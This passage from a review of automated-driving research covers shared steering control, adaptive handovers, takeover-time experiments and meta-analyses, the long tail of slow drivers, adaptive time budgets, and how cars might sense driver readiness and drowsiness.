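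Average conflict torque did not differ clearly between the two versions. Drivers pushed against the shared controller more often, but with lower peak torque. George and colleagues treat their findings as preliminary because the participants were all 23 to 36 years old and came from one university community.

### Reliance and after-effects

A driver whose hands are on the wheel can still leave the steering to the motor. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) tested 18 people in a simulator on double lane changes, out of the lane and back. When the guidance had a fixed strength, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the motor. In the spring model this lowers $K_d$, so the machine gains authority when the driver is least likely to notice its mistakes.

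Bhardwaj and colleagues saw signs of the same thing. When the machine missed an obstacle, drivers swerved later and wider than when both driver and machine could detect it. This happened with shared steering and with the button. The researchers suspect that the drivers were waiting for the machine to act, and that the experiment's motor was too stiff.

Reliance also causes trouble when the support stops. Suppose holding the wheel in a bend takes 3 N·m, because the road pulls it back towards the centre, and the motor supplies 2 N·m of that. If the motor cuts out mid-bend, the driver is applying only 1 N·m, and the wheel starts to straighten. An alert driver can correct this quickly, but someone who has followed the guidance for an hour may at first misjudge the extra force needed.

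Shared steering could improve or weaken drivers' skill in the longer term. The racing-simulator study weakly suggested that help from a machine can slow learning. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) instead uses haptic guidance to teach people to drive a race car, and recruited 48 participants for a simulator experiment. Unlike ordinary lane-keeping assistance, a teaching system has to reduce its help as the driver improves, until the driver no longer needs it.

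### Changing the machine's share

A fixed stiffness suits only some situations. A stiff motor helps a driver who is drifting out of the lane but hinders one who is steering around something the machine has not detected. Adaptive authority means changing the machine's share of control during the drive, usually according to the danger or the driver's state.

In Izadi and Ghasemi's design, the software keeps choosing the motor's stiffness and damping to minimise a cost, which in simplified form is:

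$$J = \int \left( w_1\,|\theta_d - \theta| + w_2\,|\theta_a - \theta| + w_3\,|\tau| \right) dt$$

The first term penalises departures from the driver's target, the second penalises departures from the machine's target, and the third penalises the torque $\tau$ between driver and machine. If the driver's arms are stiff enough to make the turn, the weights are 0.2, 0 and 0.8, so the machine's target has no effect and the motor softens. If the arms are too slack, the weights become 0, 0.8 and 0.2, and the motor stiffens and steers towards the machine's target. Both settings ended the deadlock in the simulated disagreement over the obstacle.

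Under this rule, a firm grip counts as a sign that the driver is in command. But a frightened driver steering towards a hidden motorcycle also grips firmly, and a relaxed driver may have chosen the better side. The simulation also assumes that the software is given the driver's target and stiffness, which a real car would have to estimate.

One way to estimate stiffness is to measure muscle activity in the forearm with electrodes on the skin. In the 2021 study of distracted drivers, guidance that adapted to these signals reduced workload and the risk of leaving the lane, compared with fixed guidance and with no guidance. This held for attentive drivers too. Few people will wear electrodes for everyday driving, so a production car would need a substitute, such as a grip sensor in the wheel.

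Other designs use danger instead, as Zhao and colleagues' controller did. In the thesis *Shared Control Strategies for Automated Vehicles*, Marcano Sandoval (2022) combined a controller of adjustable strength with a separate module that sets how much authority the controller has, and tested the system with participants in two cases, driver distraction and overtaking on a road with oncoming traffic. Marcano Sandoval argues that the machine should supervise the driver, rather than the reverse, because people are poor supervisors.

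Another option is to penalise intervention itself. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) applies this to speed during lane changes. Its controller adds only as much acceleration or braking as it needs to keep the surrounding traffic acceptably smooth. In simulations based on recorded traffic, cars using it changed lanes earlier than Level 2 cars, with slightly less stability.

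### Returning the steering gradually

Adaptive authority can also make a handover more gradual. After a takeover request, the motor can reduce its stiffness over several seconds, so a driver in a bend does not suddenly have to supply all the torque.

When the motor's stiffness falls at a steady rate, the driver's share of authority rises slowly at first and then faster. Suppose the stiffness falls evenly from 4 N·m per radian to zero over four seconds. The driver's share, $K_d/(K_d+K_a)$, then rises as follows.

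| Time since the reduction began | Driver with stiffness 4 | Driver with stiffness 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50% | 20% |
| 1 s | 57% | 25% |
| 2 s | 67% | 33% |
| 3 s | 80% | 50% |
| 4 s | 100% | 100% |

The driver with the loose grip receives half of the authority in the last second. A better schedule would respond to what the driver is doing. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) proposes one that treats driver and machine as two players in a game, each with its own steering goals. The weight shifts from the machine's goals to the driver's at a pace that depends on how well the driver is performing. The method also accounts for the driver's habits, so that by the end of the transition the car is moving as the driver would steer it. In simulated lane changes based on an ISO standard test, the car followed its path more closely and more stably than with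 conventional transitions. The researchers have not yet tested the method with human drivers but plan to do so next.

In *A Novel Human-Machine Collaboration Approach for Autonomous Driving with Hand Gesture-based Guidance*, Zhang, Hu and Lv describe any such transfer as a trade-off between response time and robustness. If the machine gives up control slowly, it protects a driver who is still working out what is happening, but it resists one who has already seen the hazard and needs to swerve.

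A gradual transfer also requires a machine that still steers sensibly while it hands over control. That is a reasonable assumption when the car is approaching a planned motorway exit. But if the software has lost track of the lane, every extra second of motor torque may push the car the wrong way, and in a silent failure the gradual release never begins. Some benefits also end with the transfer. In *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) blended speed commands for cars following each other closely. They could guarantee that disturbances would not grow along the line only while the driver's share of control was below 32.7%.

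### Who is in charge of the wheel?

Critics of continuous sharing object that it hides who is in charge. When a button switches control, either the driver or the car is steering, and it can be clear which. When the driver and the motor both apply torque to the steering column, the angle of the wheel does not show who turned it, and the driver may not be sure. One participant in George and colleagues' study felt less responsible when the motor seemed to force certain moves, and described an ambiguous middle ground in which the driver could intervene but the car could also finish the manoeuvre alone. A car could log both torques and show afterwards who pushed which way, but this would not help a driver during a swerve.

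Defenders reply that the driver's hands stay on the wheel, so the driver never has to find it, work out which mode the car is in and start steering. George and colleagues' participants said continuous access to the wheel helped them feel in control, and one felt less responsible under traded control because it let them physically disengage. Ratings of responsibility were fairly high in both versions and did not differ significantly.

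The reply is right that shared steering keeps the driver's hands on the wheel, but the distracted drivers who loosened their grip show that a driver can hold the wheel without actively steering. Shared steering shortens the physical part of a takeover more than it shortens the time a driver needs to notice a problem.

De Winter and colleagues present both sides of the debate over haptic shared control. They cite an earlier review by one of them that found only "meagre performance benefits" over manual driving. The argument in favour is that sharing control is meant to keep drivers involved so that they catch the automation's errors, not to improve lane-keeping. On that view, it should be compared with traded control, but few experiments have tested the two side by side. The three agree that sharing works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading in simple ones. An empty motorway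 would favour trading, since the machine seldom needs correcting there and a driver gains little from holding a wheel that steers itself.

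## How long drivers take to resume control: the takeover experiments

When driver and machine take turns driving, the machine has to keep driving until the person is ready. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments to measure how long that takes, most of them since 2015. The average times are mostly between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, but the car also has to wait for the slowest drivers, and averages are little guide to how long they take.

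### A typical trial

Nearly all the experiments take place in driving simulators, because nobody can send volunteers towards a real crash. An experiment at Delft University of Technology is a good example. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested 57 people aged 18 to 72 in a simulator with three large screens and a seat that did not move. After a briefing and ten minutes of practice, each person went through this sequence nine times:

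1. The car drives itself at 100 km/h along a two-lane motorway. The driver does a memory task, watching a blue box jump around a display and pressing a button when it returns to an earlier position.
2. After 30 to 60 seconds, at a random moment, the car beeps three times and "Please Take Over!" appears on the windscreen. A crash blocks the lane 7 seconds ahead, or 194 metres.
3. The driver abandons the task and takes the controls. The first deliberate steering or braking ends the takeover time.
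4. The driver changes lanes, passes the crash, moves back and returns control to the car.
5. During a break, the driver rates the takeover and states how much more or less time would have been better.

The nine trials combined three traffic densities with three difficulty levels of the memory task. The researchers varied the order of the trials between participants so that practice would not favour any one combination.

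Other experiments follow much the same plan. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 of them in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*. Almost all began with practice, and in 20 the driver had to take over because of a blocked lane or roadworks. Playing a game was the most common distraction. In 29 experiments the car always issued a takeover request, but in six it never did, so drivers had to notice the problem themselves.

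A hand landing on the steering wheel moves it slightly, so researchers have to decide what counts as a deliberate input. Many require the wheel to turn 2 degrees or the brake pedal to move 10% of its travel. Others use lower thresholds or count the press of a button, so a difference of a few tenths of a second between two experiments may come only from how they define an input.

### What the experiments found

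*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is still the largest meta-analysis of takeover times. It statistically pools the results of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Most studies tested several conditions, such as reading and not reading, and the researchers collected the mean takeover time for each condition, 520 in all. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest mean came from an experiment in which the car counted down for 60 seconds, so drivers didn't need to hurry.

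Comparing conditions within the same experiment gives the best evidence about causes, because the simulator, the instructions and usually the event stay the same. The table shows the average differences Zhang and colleagues found from such comparisons.

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
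| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Visual task with free hands instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Request with sound instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |

*Five studies or fewer.

At 130 km/h, a car travels 48 metres in the 1.33 seconds that a handheld device adds to the takeover. Looking at something else adds much less time if the driver's hands are free. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, describe a takeover as physical, visual and mental preparation happening in parallel, so the slowest of the three determines how long it takes. A driver who is eating, for example, may decide to swerve before finding somewhere to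 put the food. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and that a mounted display could be safer.

Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, although older people react more slowly in simple laboratory tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously and getting less absorbed in other tasks.

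A newer meta-analysis of 51 studies, by Sekadakis and Yannis, differs on two points. It found that takeover times were about 11% shorter for each step up in traffic volume and about 37% longer when requests were urgent. NRSO, a Greek road safety observatory, reports that the meta-analysis also links short takeover times to harder braking and swerving.

The older result on traffic looks more reliable, because single experiments that vary only the traffic support it. In one by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic, 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. A regression across experiments can mix the effect of traffic with the effects of other differences between the experiments. The same problem may explain the odd result for urgency, since single experiments mostly show drivers reacting faster when they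 have less time.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles published up to 2025 and did not try to replace the 2.72 seconds with a better average. They found no agreement on a takeover time that would apply in all situations. (They describe the 2019 data as 520 takeovers, but each of the 520 figures is an average over a group of people.)

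### Why more time makes drivers slower

Giving drivers more time delays their takeover by more than a second. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that Summala drew in 2000 for braking in ordinary cars, between how fast drivers can react and how fast they are motivated to. A driver with 3 seconds left grabs the wheel, while one with 15 seconds can finish a sentence, put the phone away, adjust the seat and check the mirrors before steering. Most of that is sensible, so a longer takeover time can indicate a better takeover.

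Drivers use only a small part of the extra time in this way. The table shows results from an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024) at 60 km/h, as Liang and colleagues report in their review. The last column is the difference between the first two.

| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left after the first input |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.9 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.0 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.5 s |
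| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.9 s |

Drivers had 12 more seconds with the longest time budget than with the shortest, but took only about one second longer to respond. That left them about 11 more seconds to look around, slow down and change lanes. Sekadakis and Yannis found an even weaker relationship, with takeover time rising by 1.8% for each extra second of budget, or about half a second for ten extra seconds in a typical takeover.

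A manufacturer that advertises a short average takeover time may therefore have achieved it by warning drivers late. Zhang and colleagues argue that designers should not treat a low average as a goal in itself. They recommend giving drivers enough time to take over, for instance by using longer-range sensors.

### Test drivers and real roads

Companies that test self-driving prototypes on public roads have recorded much shorter times. Favarò and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds from these data. Google reported 0.84 seconds for its professional test drivers, based on 272 events.

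Liang and colleagues treat this gap as a difference between real cars and simulators, but the people and their tasks differ too. A test driver is paid to watch the road and expects the prototype to fail, while a simulator volunteer has often been told to play a game. An earlier meta-analysis found that people driving ordinary cars respond to sudden events in about one second, so the test drivers reacted roughly as fast as someone who was already driving. Their times are a reasonable guide to how fast a Level 2 driver who is watching closely would react, but a poor guide for a Level 3 driver who is reading.

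A fairer comparison needs ordinary drivers on a real road. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared 12 people driving a Tesla with Autopilot on English motorways with 26 others driving a simulated car. A recorded voice asked both groups to resume control, and drivers could wait until they felt it was safe.

| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to resume control | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
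| Longest time | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

The real road probably accounts for only part of the 1.5-second difference. The Tesla drivers had taken extra driver training and used driver assistance before, while the simulator group had not used driver assistance. They also had a safety driver beside them and instructions to monitor the state of the Autopilot. The Tesla drivers could take over by braking, steering or pushing a stalk, whereas the simulator group had to press a button on a tablet in the centre of the car.

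Eriksson and colleagues conclude that simulators are good at showing relative differences, partly because times in the simulator and on the road correlated strongly. But they sorted each set of times from shortest to longest before correlating them, and almost any two sets correlate strongly after that. The result suggests that the two sets of times have similar distributions, but it doesn't show that a change that slows drivers in a simulator also slows them on the road.

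There is also better evidence, from real roads, that practice matters. Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023), in *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, observed 20 people in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco, in a car whose automation the researchers simulated. The drivers resumed control faster as they gained experience. The researchers conclude that people need repeated exposure before they can take over easily. That is a problem for Level 3 cars, because drivers will practise less often as the automation improves.

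### The slow drivers behind the average

Eriksson and Stanton had already warned against designing for the average. In their *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), 26 drivers resumed control without time pressure, sometimes after reading a newspaper and sometimes after monitoring the system. They took much longer than earlier studies had reported, and their times were longer and more varied after reading.

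In the largest meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues report an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation describes the spread between the means of 520 conditions. Each mean averages out the differences between the people in that condition, so the figure does not show how many individuals are slow. It would be a mistake to assume a bell curve and infer that about 97.5% of drivers would respond within 5.6 seconds.

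Li and colleagues (2018) tested older drivers who were reading when the takeover request came and had plenty of time to respond. The drivers' mean takeover time was 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds.

Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side, because nobody can respond in less than zero seconds but some people take very long. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. With a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, its parameters are:

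$$\sigma^2 = \ln\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{m^2}\right), \qquad \mu = \ln m - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

For this condition, $\sigma$ is 0.41 and $\mu$ is 1.38. The share of drivers who take longer than $t$ seconds is then:

$$P(T>t) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table gives the results, along with the distance a car travels in the meantime at a constant 130 km/h.

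| Time since the request | Drivers who have not yet responded | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 4.33 s (the mean) | 42% | 156 m |
| 7 s | 8% | 253 m |
| 10 s | 1% | 361 m |
| 14 s | 0.1% | 506 m |

About one driver in 12 would still not have touched the controls after 7 seconds, the time that many experiments allow for a takeover. In a million such takeovers, about 12,000 drivers would take longer than 10 seconds. These drivers would also need time to brake or swerve after their first input.

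The choice of distribution matters most for the slowest drivers. An ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation puts 7% of drivers above 7 seconds, nearly the same share, but only 0.1% above 10 seconds.

A modest rise in the average takeover time can go with a much larger rise in the share of slow drivers. Körber and colleagues' young drivers with no other task in light traffic took an average of 2.58 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.97, and the same calculation puts only 0.2% of them above 7 seconds. The older readers' mean was 1.7 times as long, but their estimated share above 7 seconds was almost 50 times as large. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding, across the literature, of a strong correlation (0.82) between a condition's mean and its standard deviation.

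These percentages illustrate the problem but are not predictions of crashes. Li and colleagues' drivers had no reason to hurry, and many would have responded sooner if a crash had been 7 seconds away. The lognormal shape is also an assumption, and a small experiment includes too few slow drivers to check it beyond 10 seconds. Zhang and colleagues warn that they cannot determine from their data what time budget is safe, because crashes depend on rare extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

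Missing data make the slow drivers even harder to find. A driver who does not respond before the simulated car hits the obstacle has no takeover time to record, and Zhang and colleagues note that the reported means leave such drivers out. Suppose an experiment gave the older readers a 7-second budget and everyone reacted as before. The 8% who needed longer would fail to respond in time, and leaving them out would lower the average from 4.3 to 3.9 seconds. The omission also exaggerates how much faster people respond when the budget is short.

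### Adaptive time budgets

No single time budget suits both a driver who responds in 2 seconds and one who needs 8. One remedy is to adjust the budget to the driver and the situation. In their review, Liang and colleagues propose a simple rule:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

The car would predict the takeover time before it issued the request, using information such as the surrounding traffic and whether the driver is holding something. The buffer gives the driver time for the manoeuvre that follows the first input, and it also allows for errors in the prediction. If the car predicts 3 seconds and adds a 5-second buffer, a driver who needs 5 seconds still has 3 seconds left for the manoeuvre.

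To estimate how large the buffer should be, Liang and colleagues subtracted typical takeover times from the budgets that earlier experiments had recommended. The average buffer was 6 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The buffer estimate is probably low, because in eight of the eleven experiments they list, the researchers recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they had tested. An experiment that compares only 4 and 7 seconds can't show that 7 is enough, even if it shows that 7 is better.

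The Delft experiment was meant to measure the buffer directly. With a fixed budget of 7 seconds, nobody crashed, but drivers generally wanted more time. Heavier traffic made them less satisfied and more worried, and they braked harder. Drivers who had 5 or 6 seconds left after their first input did best on most measures, with little difference between the two. Drivers who had responded within about 3 seconds wanted a buffer of 6.35 seconds, and slower drivers wanted 5.30 seconds.

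Liang and colleagues turned these preferences into a rule. The car adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. A driver with a predicted time of 2 seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one with a predicted time of 5 seconds would get 10.3.

This rule has an odd result near the threshold. A driver predicted to take 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but one predicted to take 3.1 gets only 8.4, so the slower driver gets less time. The researchers also fitted a straight line to the preferred budgets, which avoids the jump:

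$$\text{preferred budget} = 0.86 \times \text{takeover time} + 6.14$$

A more basic weakness is that every budget was 7 seconds, so the buffer was always 7 seconds minus the driver's takeover time. Drivers with 6 seconds left had responded after one second, and they may have done well because they were skilled or because the scene was easy. The researchers didn't test whether a slow driver would do equally well with a longer budget. They also couldn't observe buffers much above 6 seconds, so their finding that the benefit levels off at 5 to 6 seconds relies on data that end near that point.

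Liang and colleagues compared the adaptive rule with the fixed 7 seconds and found that the adaptive rule's average error in matching drivers' preferred time budgets was 13% smaller. But since drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds, a longer fixed budget might also have matched better. Nobody in the experiment drove with an adaptive budget, and the researchers name testing this as the next step.

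Even a perfect prediction of the driver's response would help only if the car could identify the problem early enough. At 130 km/h, a time budget of 10.3 seconds requires 372 metres of warning. A map can provide that for a motorway exit or known roadworks, but a camera may not recognise a stopped car at that distance, and nothing can provide it when another car suddenly cuts in. Liang and colleagues therefore intend the method for takeovers that are not time-critical.

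### Can a request come too early?

Liang and colleagues argue in their review that asking drivers to take over earlier helps up to a point and then does harm. They draw the relationship between time budget and outcome as an inverted U, which rises as drivers get enough time and then declines gently. A driver who is asked very early may look up at an empty road, decide the request is a false alarm and go back to reading. Very early requests also waste time that the car could have spent driving itself.

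The evidence for the rising part of the curve is good, but there is little evidence for the decline. Liang and colleagues present the curve as a qualitative proposal and call for experiments to measure it. Soares and colleagues report that in a simulator study by Wan and Wu, with time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds, the probability of a crash fell to nearly zero above 10 seconds and stayed there. This is a plateau rather than a decline, and older people in another experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15.

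The best evidence that asking too early does harm concerns drivers' attention and comfort. In a test of two-stage warnings, where a first signal tells drivers to get ready and a second tells them to act, drivers preferred an interval of 7 seconds between the signals. With 9 seconds, they paid more attention to their other task. This is a drawback, but a small one compared with a driver running out of time. On current evidence, it is better for a car to ask too early than too late. Displaying the reason for the request, such as roadworks in 800 metres, might also make drivers less likely to dismiss an early warning.

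### Volunteers who expect the request

The people in these experiments differ from the owner of a Level 3 car in ways that mostly make them faster. They have usually just practised taking over, and they know the experiment is about automated driving. In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the same people went through several conditions. Since the second takeover is about a second faster than the first, averages over many trials understate how long a driver needs for a first real request. Drivers who could tell from a regular schedule or the surroundings that a request was coming also responded about half a second faster.

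The Delft researchers reduced these effects by varying the order of the trials and the timing of the requests, but they accept that some learning may remain. Their participants could not predict exactly when a request would come, but they knew that each short drive would end in a takeover, whereas a commuter may go for weeks without one.

Volunteers in these experiments are also more alert than many drivers will be. In the Delft trials, automated driving lasted at most a minute before each takeover request, and on the English motorways requests came every 30 to 45 seconds. Bourrelly and colleagues found that drivers reacted more slowly and swerved more sharply after a longer period of automated driving. Of the 36 experiments in the review by Soares and colleagues, only Wan and Wu's included drivers who were napping. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness or the length of the automated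 drive in their analysis because too few papers recorded them.

On the other hand, simulators may overstate takeover times, because volunteers may hurry less than they would on a road when a crash cannot hurt anyone. The faster times in the Tesla study are consistent with this. Nobody knows how much this offsets the errors that make measured times too short, so the experiments are more reliable for comparisons, such as how much holding a phone delays a driver, than for the number of seconds a driver needs.

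Participants in a takeover experiment may still expect a request to take over, even in real traffic. For *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors into Dutch traffic jams. The assessors sat in the back of a car, behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen, while a hidden driver simulated the automation. They received 88 takeover requests and took over another 43 times without one. Most kept watching the road throughout, although the rules for Level 3 would have let them look away. The researchers had told them to monitor the system, and they were experts in judging other people's driving, so their vigilance does not indicate how an ordinary owner will behave after six months of uneventful commuting.

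## Whether a driver is ready to resume control

A driver is ready to resume control when they have their hands and feet at the controls, are aware of the traffic, and can keep stable control of the car. A short takeover time does not establish all three. When a lorry has broken down ahead, for example, a driver can have both hands on the wheel without knowing that a motorcycle is overtaking. A driver who has seen the motorcycle may still steer too far and weave for the next half minute.

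Researchers can time hand and foot movements to a fraction of a second, but awareness is harder to measure. They can stop the simulator, blank the screens and ask drivers where the other vehicles were, or record when drivers first look at the things they need to know about. Vogelpohl and colleagues took the second approach in a 2018 experiment and found that distracted drivers needed extra time to look at the mirror and speedometer after switching the automation off.

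### How people drive after taking over

Merat and colleagues (2014, summarised in a review by McDonald and colleagues) used a simulator to study how long drivers take to regain stable control. In one condition the automation switched off after six minutes, and in the other it switched off once the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds. Drivers who had been looking away took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to stabilise it fully, during which a car at 110 km/h travels 1.2 kilometres.

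McDonald and colleagues treat the second condition as similar to a silent failure, but that condition combined a surprise with a distracted driver, so the 40 seconds may not apply to someone who was watching the road. Unsteady steering also doesn't always lead to a crash, and how much it matters depends on the room available. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If its position varies around the middle in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, it almost never crosses a line. With a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, it is over a line about 3% of the time.

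The review also covers experiments that changed one condition and measured the driving that followed:

- With shorter time budgets, drivers crashed more often, braked and swerved harder, and kept their lane less well.
- Drivers busy with another task came closer to a collision, and in heavy traffic they crashed more often. Holding a device made their driving worse than using a mounted one.
- When the takeover request was only visual, drivers strayed further within the lane than when it also made a sound.
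- When the automation's speed control failed completely and without warning, drivers of a Level 2 system passed the point of no return more often than drivers using only adaptive cruise control.

These results don't show why the driving got worse. Someone who must put down a phone reaches the wheel more than a second late and then has to swerve harder, even with perfect judgement. Someone else may respond promptly but steer into an occupied lane. A car could help the first driver by alerting them earlier, but the second needs help understanding the traffic. McDonald and colleagues identify the difficulty of separating these causes as an open problem. They also list 17 kinds of measure that researchers have used for takeover quality, and this variety makes it hard to pool the results as Zhang and colleagues did for takeover times.

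### Drowsiness and sleep

Automated driving gives a tired person little to do, and some people fall asleep. In a simulator experiment with hour-long automated drives, a quarter of the people in the condition that encouraged fatigue showed strong signs of it or fell asleep for a time, mostly after 20 to 40 minutes. Yet their takeovers at the end of the hour were no worse than those of people who had kept busy. This may be because many of the sleepy drivers had recovered by the time they were asked to take over. If the request had come after 30 minutes, some of them could have been asleep.

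In another experiment, however, 73 people did either a stimulating quiz or a dull monitoring task for 50 minutes before a takeover, and those with the dull task took over less well. *Asleep at the automated wheel*, a simulator study that compared 60 drivers with and without automation, suggests that cars may need to monitor fatigue or give drivers a controlled distraction to keep them alert. But a task that keeps a driver awake can also delay the takeover, particularly if it occupies the hands, which a spoken quiz would not.

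Few takeover experiments have tested drivers who were actually asleep. People who have just woken up often think and react poorly for some minutes, a state known as sleep inertia. A driver woken by the first alarm could therefore take the wheel within an acceptable time and still be unfit to drive.

### What a car can sense

Cars estimate readiness from what their sensors can observe. The main sensors each leave out something important.

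| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Torque sensor in the steering | A hand turning the wheel slightly | A light, steady grip; a weight hung on the rim |
| Touch sensor in the rim | A hand on the wheel | Whether the driver is looking or steering |
| Head tracking by camera | A face turned away from the road | Eyes that drop to a phone while the head stays still |
| Eye tracking by camera | Eyes on the road, a mirror or a phone | Whether the driver takes in what is there |
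| Eyelid tracking by camera | Slow blinks and closed eyes | Fatigue that does not yet show in the eyes |
| Heart and skin sensors | Changes in bodily arousal | What caused the change |

An eye tracker usually shines infrared light on the face, finds the pupils and calculates the direction of gaze. An error of 3 degrees shifts the estimated point of gaze by 2.6 metres at a range of 50 metres, which is most of the width of a lane. A tracker with that error can show whether the driver is looking at the road or a phone, but not which of two cars ahead the driver is looking at.

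A common measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupils, often averaged over a minute. This averaging makes it slow to respond. Five seconds after an alert driver falls asleep, the one-minute PERCLOS is only 8%, but a car at 130 km/h has travelled 180 metres. A monitor therefore also needs to react to a single long eye closure. Eyelid movements may also show some kinds of fatigue better than others. Gonçalves, Happee and Bengler, in *Drowsiness in Conditional Automation*, describe earlier eye-tracking work in which fatigue during automated driving affected how often and how long people blinked.

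Steering and pedal movements are a good source of information in ordinary driving, but *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) points out that they mostly describe what a driver does after regaining control. While the machine steers, the driver does little steering that could be analysed.

### Looking without noticing

The hardest unready drivers to detect are those who look at the road but think of something else, or who see a hazard and expect the car to deal with it. Victor and colleagues tested supervising drivers on a closed track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). After driving itself without trouble, the car failed to avoid a stationary car or a bag in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, so a camera or wheel sensor would have rated them as attentive, but 21 of the 76 still crashed while looking at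 the obstacle. Instructions about the system's limits did not prevent this either.

Eye movements can show that a driver is mentally distracted, but not reliably. In *Steering through Time*, Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues (2026) measured how long drivers' eyes rested on one point while a simulated car drove itself. Drivers' eyes moved on sooner during a phone conversation than when they had no task. A memory task, in which drivers had to recall items they had heard earlier, made no clear difference in the drives that ended with a pedestrian in the road (p = 0.89) and only a borderline difference in those that ended at a crash scene (p = 0.045).

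Combining sensors works best when they fail on different drivers. An eyelid camera can detect a sleeping driver whom a wheel sensor misses because their hands are still on the wheel. But neither sensor can detect a daydreaming driver who looks ahead with open eyes and a hand on the wheel, so combining them helps very little in that case.

### Signals from the body and the brain

Signals from the heart, the skin and the brain might fill that gap. Azimi and colleagues, from the same team at Villanova University, tested them on the same 38 drivers, whose average age was 28. Each driver went through six takeovers in a simulator. The car asked the driver to take control because a pedestrian had entered the road or a crashed or stopped vehicle blocked a lane. Before the request, the driver had no task, was holding a conversation or was doing the memory task.

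The type of hazard had a large effect on how long drivers took to clear it. With no other task, they took an average of 15.1 seconds from their first input to clear the pedestrian, and 6.5 seconds less (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.9) to clear the crash scene. They also braked harder for the pedestrian, at an average of 3.3 m/s² against 2.1 for the crash scene. Conversation shortened the time by 0.4 seconds and the memory task lengthened it by 0.05 seconds, but neither change was statistically significant. The tasks had a few smaller effects that depended on the hazard. For example, conversation made drivers' speed steadier at the crash scene but not with the pedestrian.

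The researchers' conclusion that context is the main determinant of takeover behaviour needs some qualification. The pedestrian always came before the crash scene, so practice may account for some of the 6.5 seconds. The two hazards also called for different manoeuvres. A hazard counted as cleared when the driver stopped, passed it or crossed into the next lane, and stopping for a pedestrian who is still moving takes longer than changing lanes, so the longer time does not necessarily mean a worse manoeuvre. The confidence intervals for the two tasks also extend to delays of 2 seconds or more, so the study could have missed an effect that matters on the road.

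More importantly, Azimi and colleagues compared groups of takeovers with and without a task. They did not test whether an individual driver's pulse, skin or brain signals predicted how well that driver would take over, so the result does not show that context matters more than these signals.

The signals were hard to interpret. Mental effort normally increases sweating, which makes the skin conduct electricity better. But in the pedestrian scenario, the sensors counted about two skin responses during the memory task and five with no task. The number of responses per minute did not differ clearly, so differences in the length of the recordings may explain the result. Drivers also rated the takeover as less mentally demanding after the memory task than after no task. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching the automation is itself a strain, or that drivers neglected the task to watch the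 road. If several causes can produce the same reading, a car cannot determine from that reading alone whether the driver is ready.

Hakiminejad and colleagues looked at how the drivers differed before they reached the simulator. For seven days, participants wore a wristband and answered up to four short surveys a day. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in each measure came from differences between people:

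$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{between}}{\sigma^2_{between} + \sigma^2_{within}}$$

An ICC near 1 means that people differ from each other but each stays much the same from one measurement to the next.

| Measure | ICC |
|---|---|
| Heart-rate variability during sleep | 0.82 |
| Stress | 0.39 |
| Pleasant or unpleasant mood | 0.33 |
| Emotional arousal | 0.21 |
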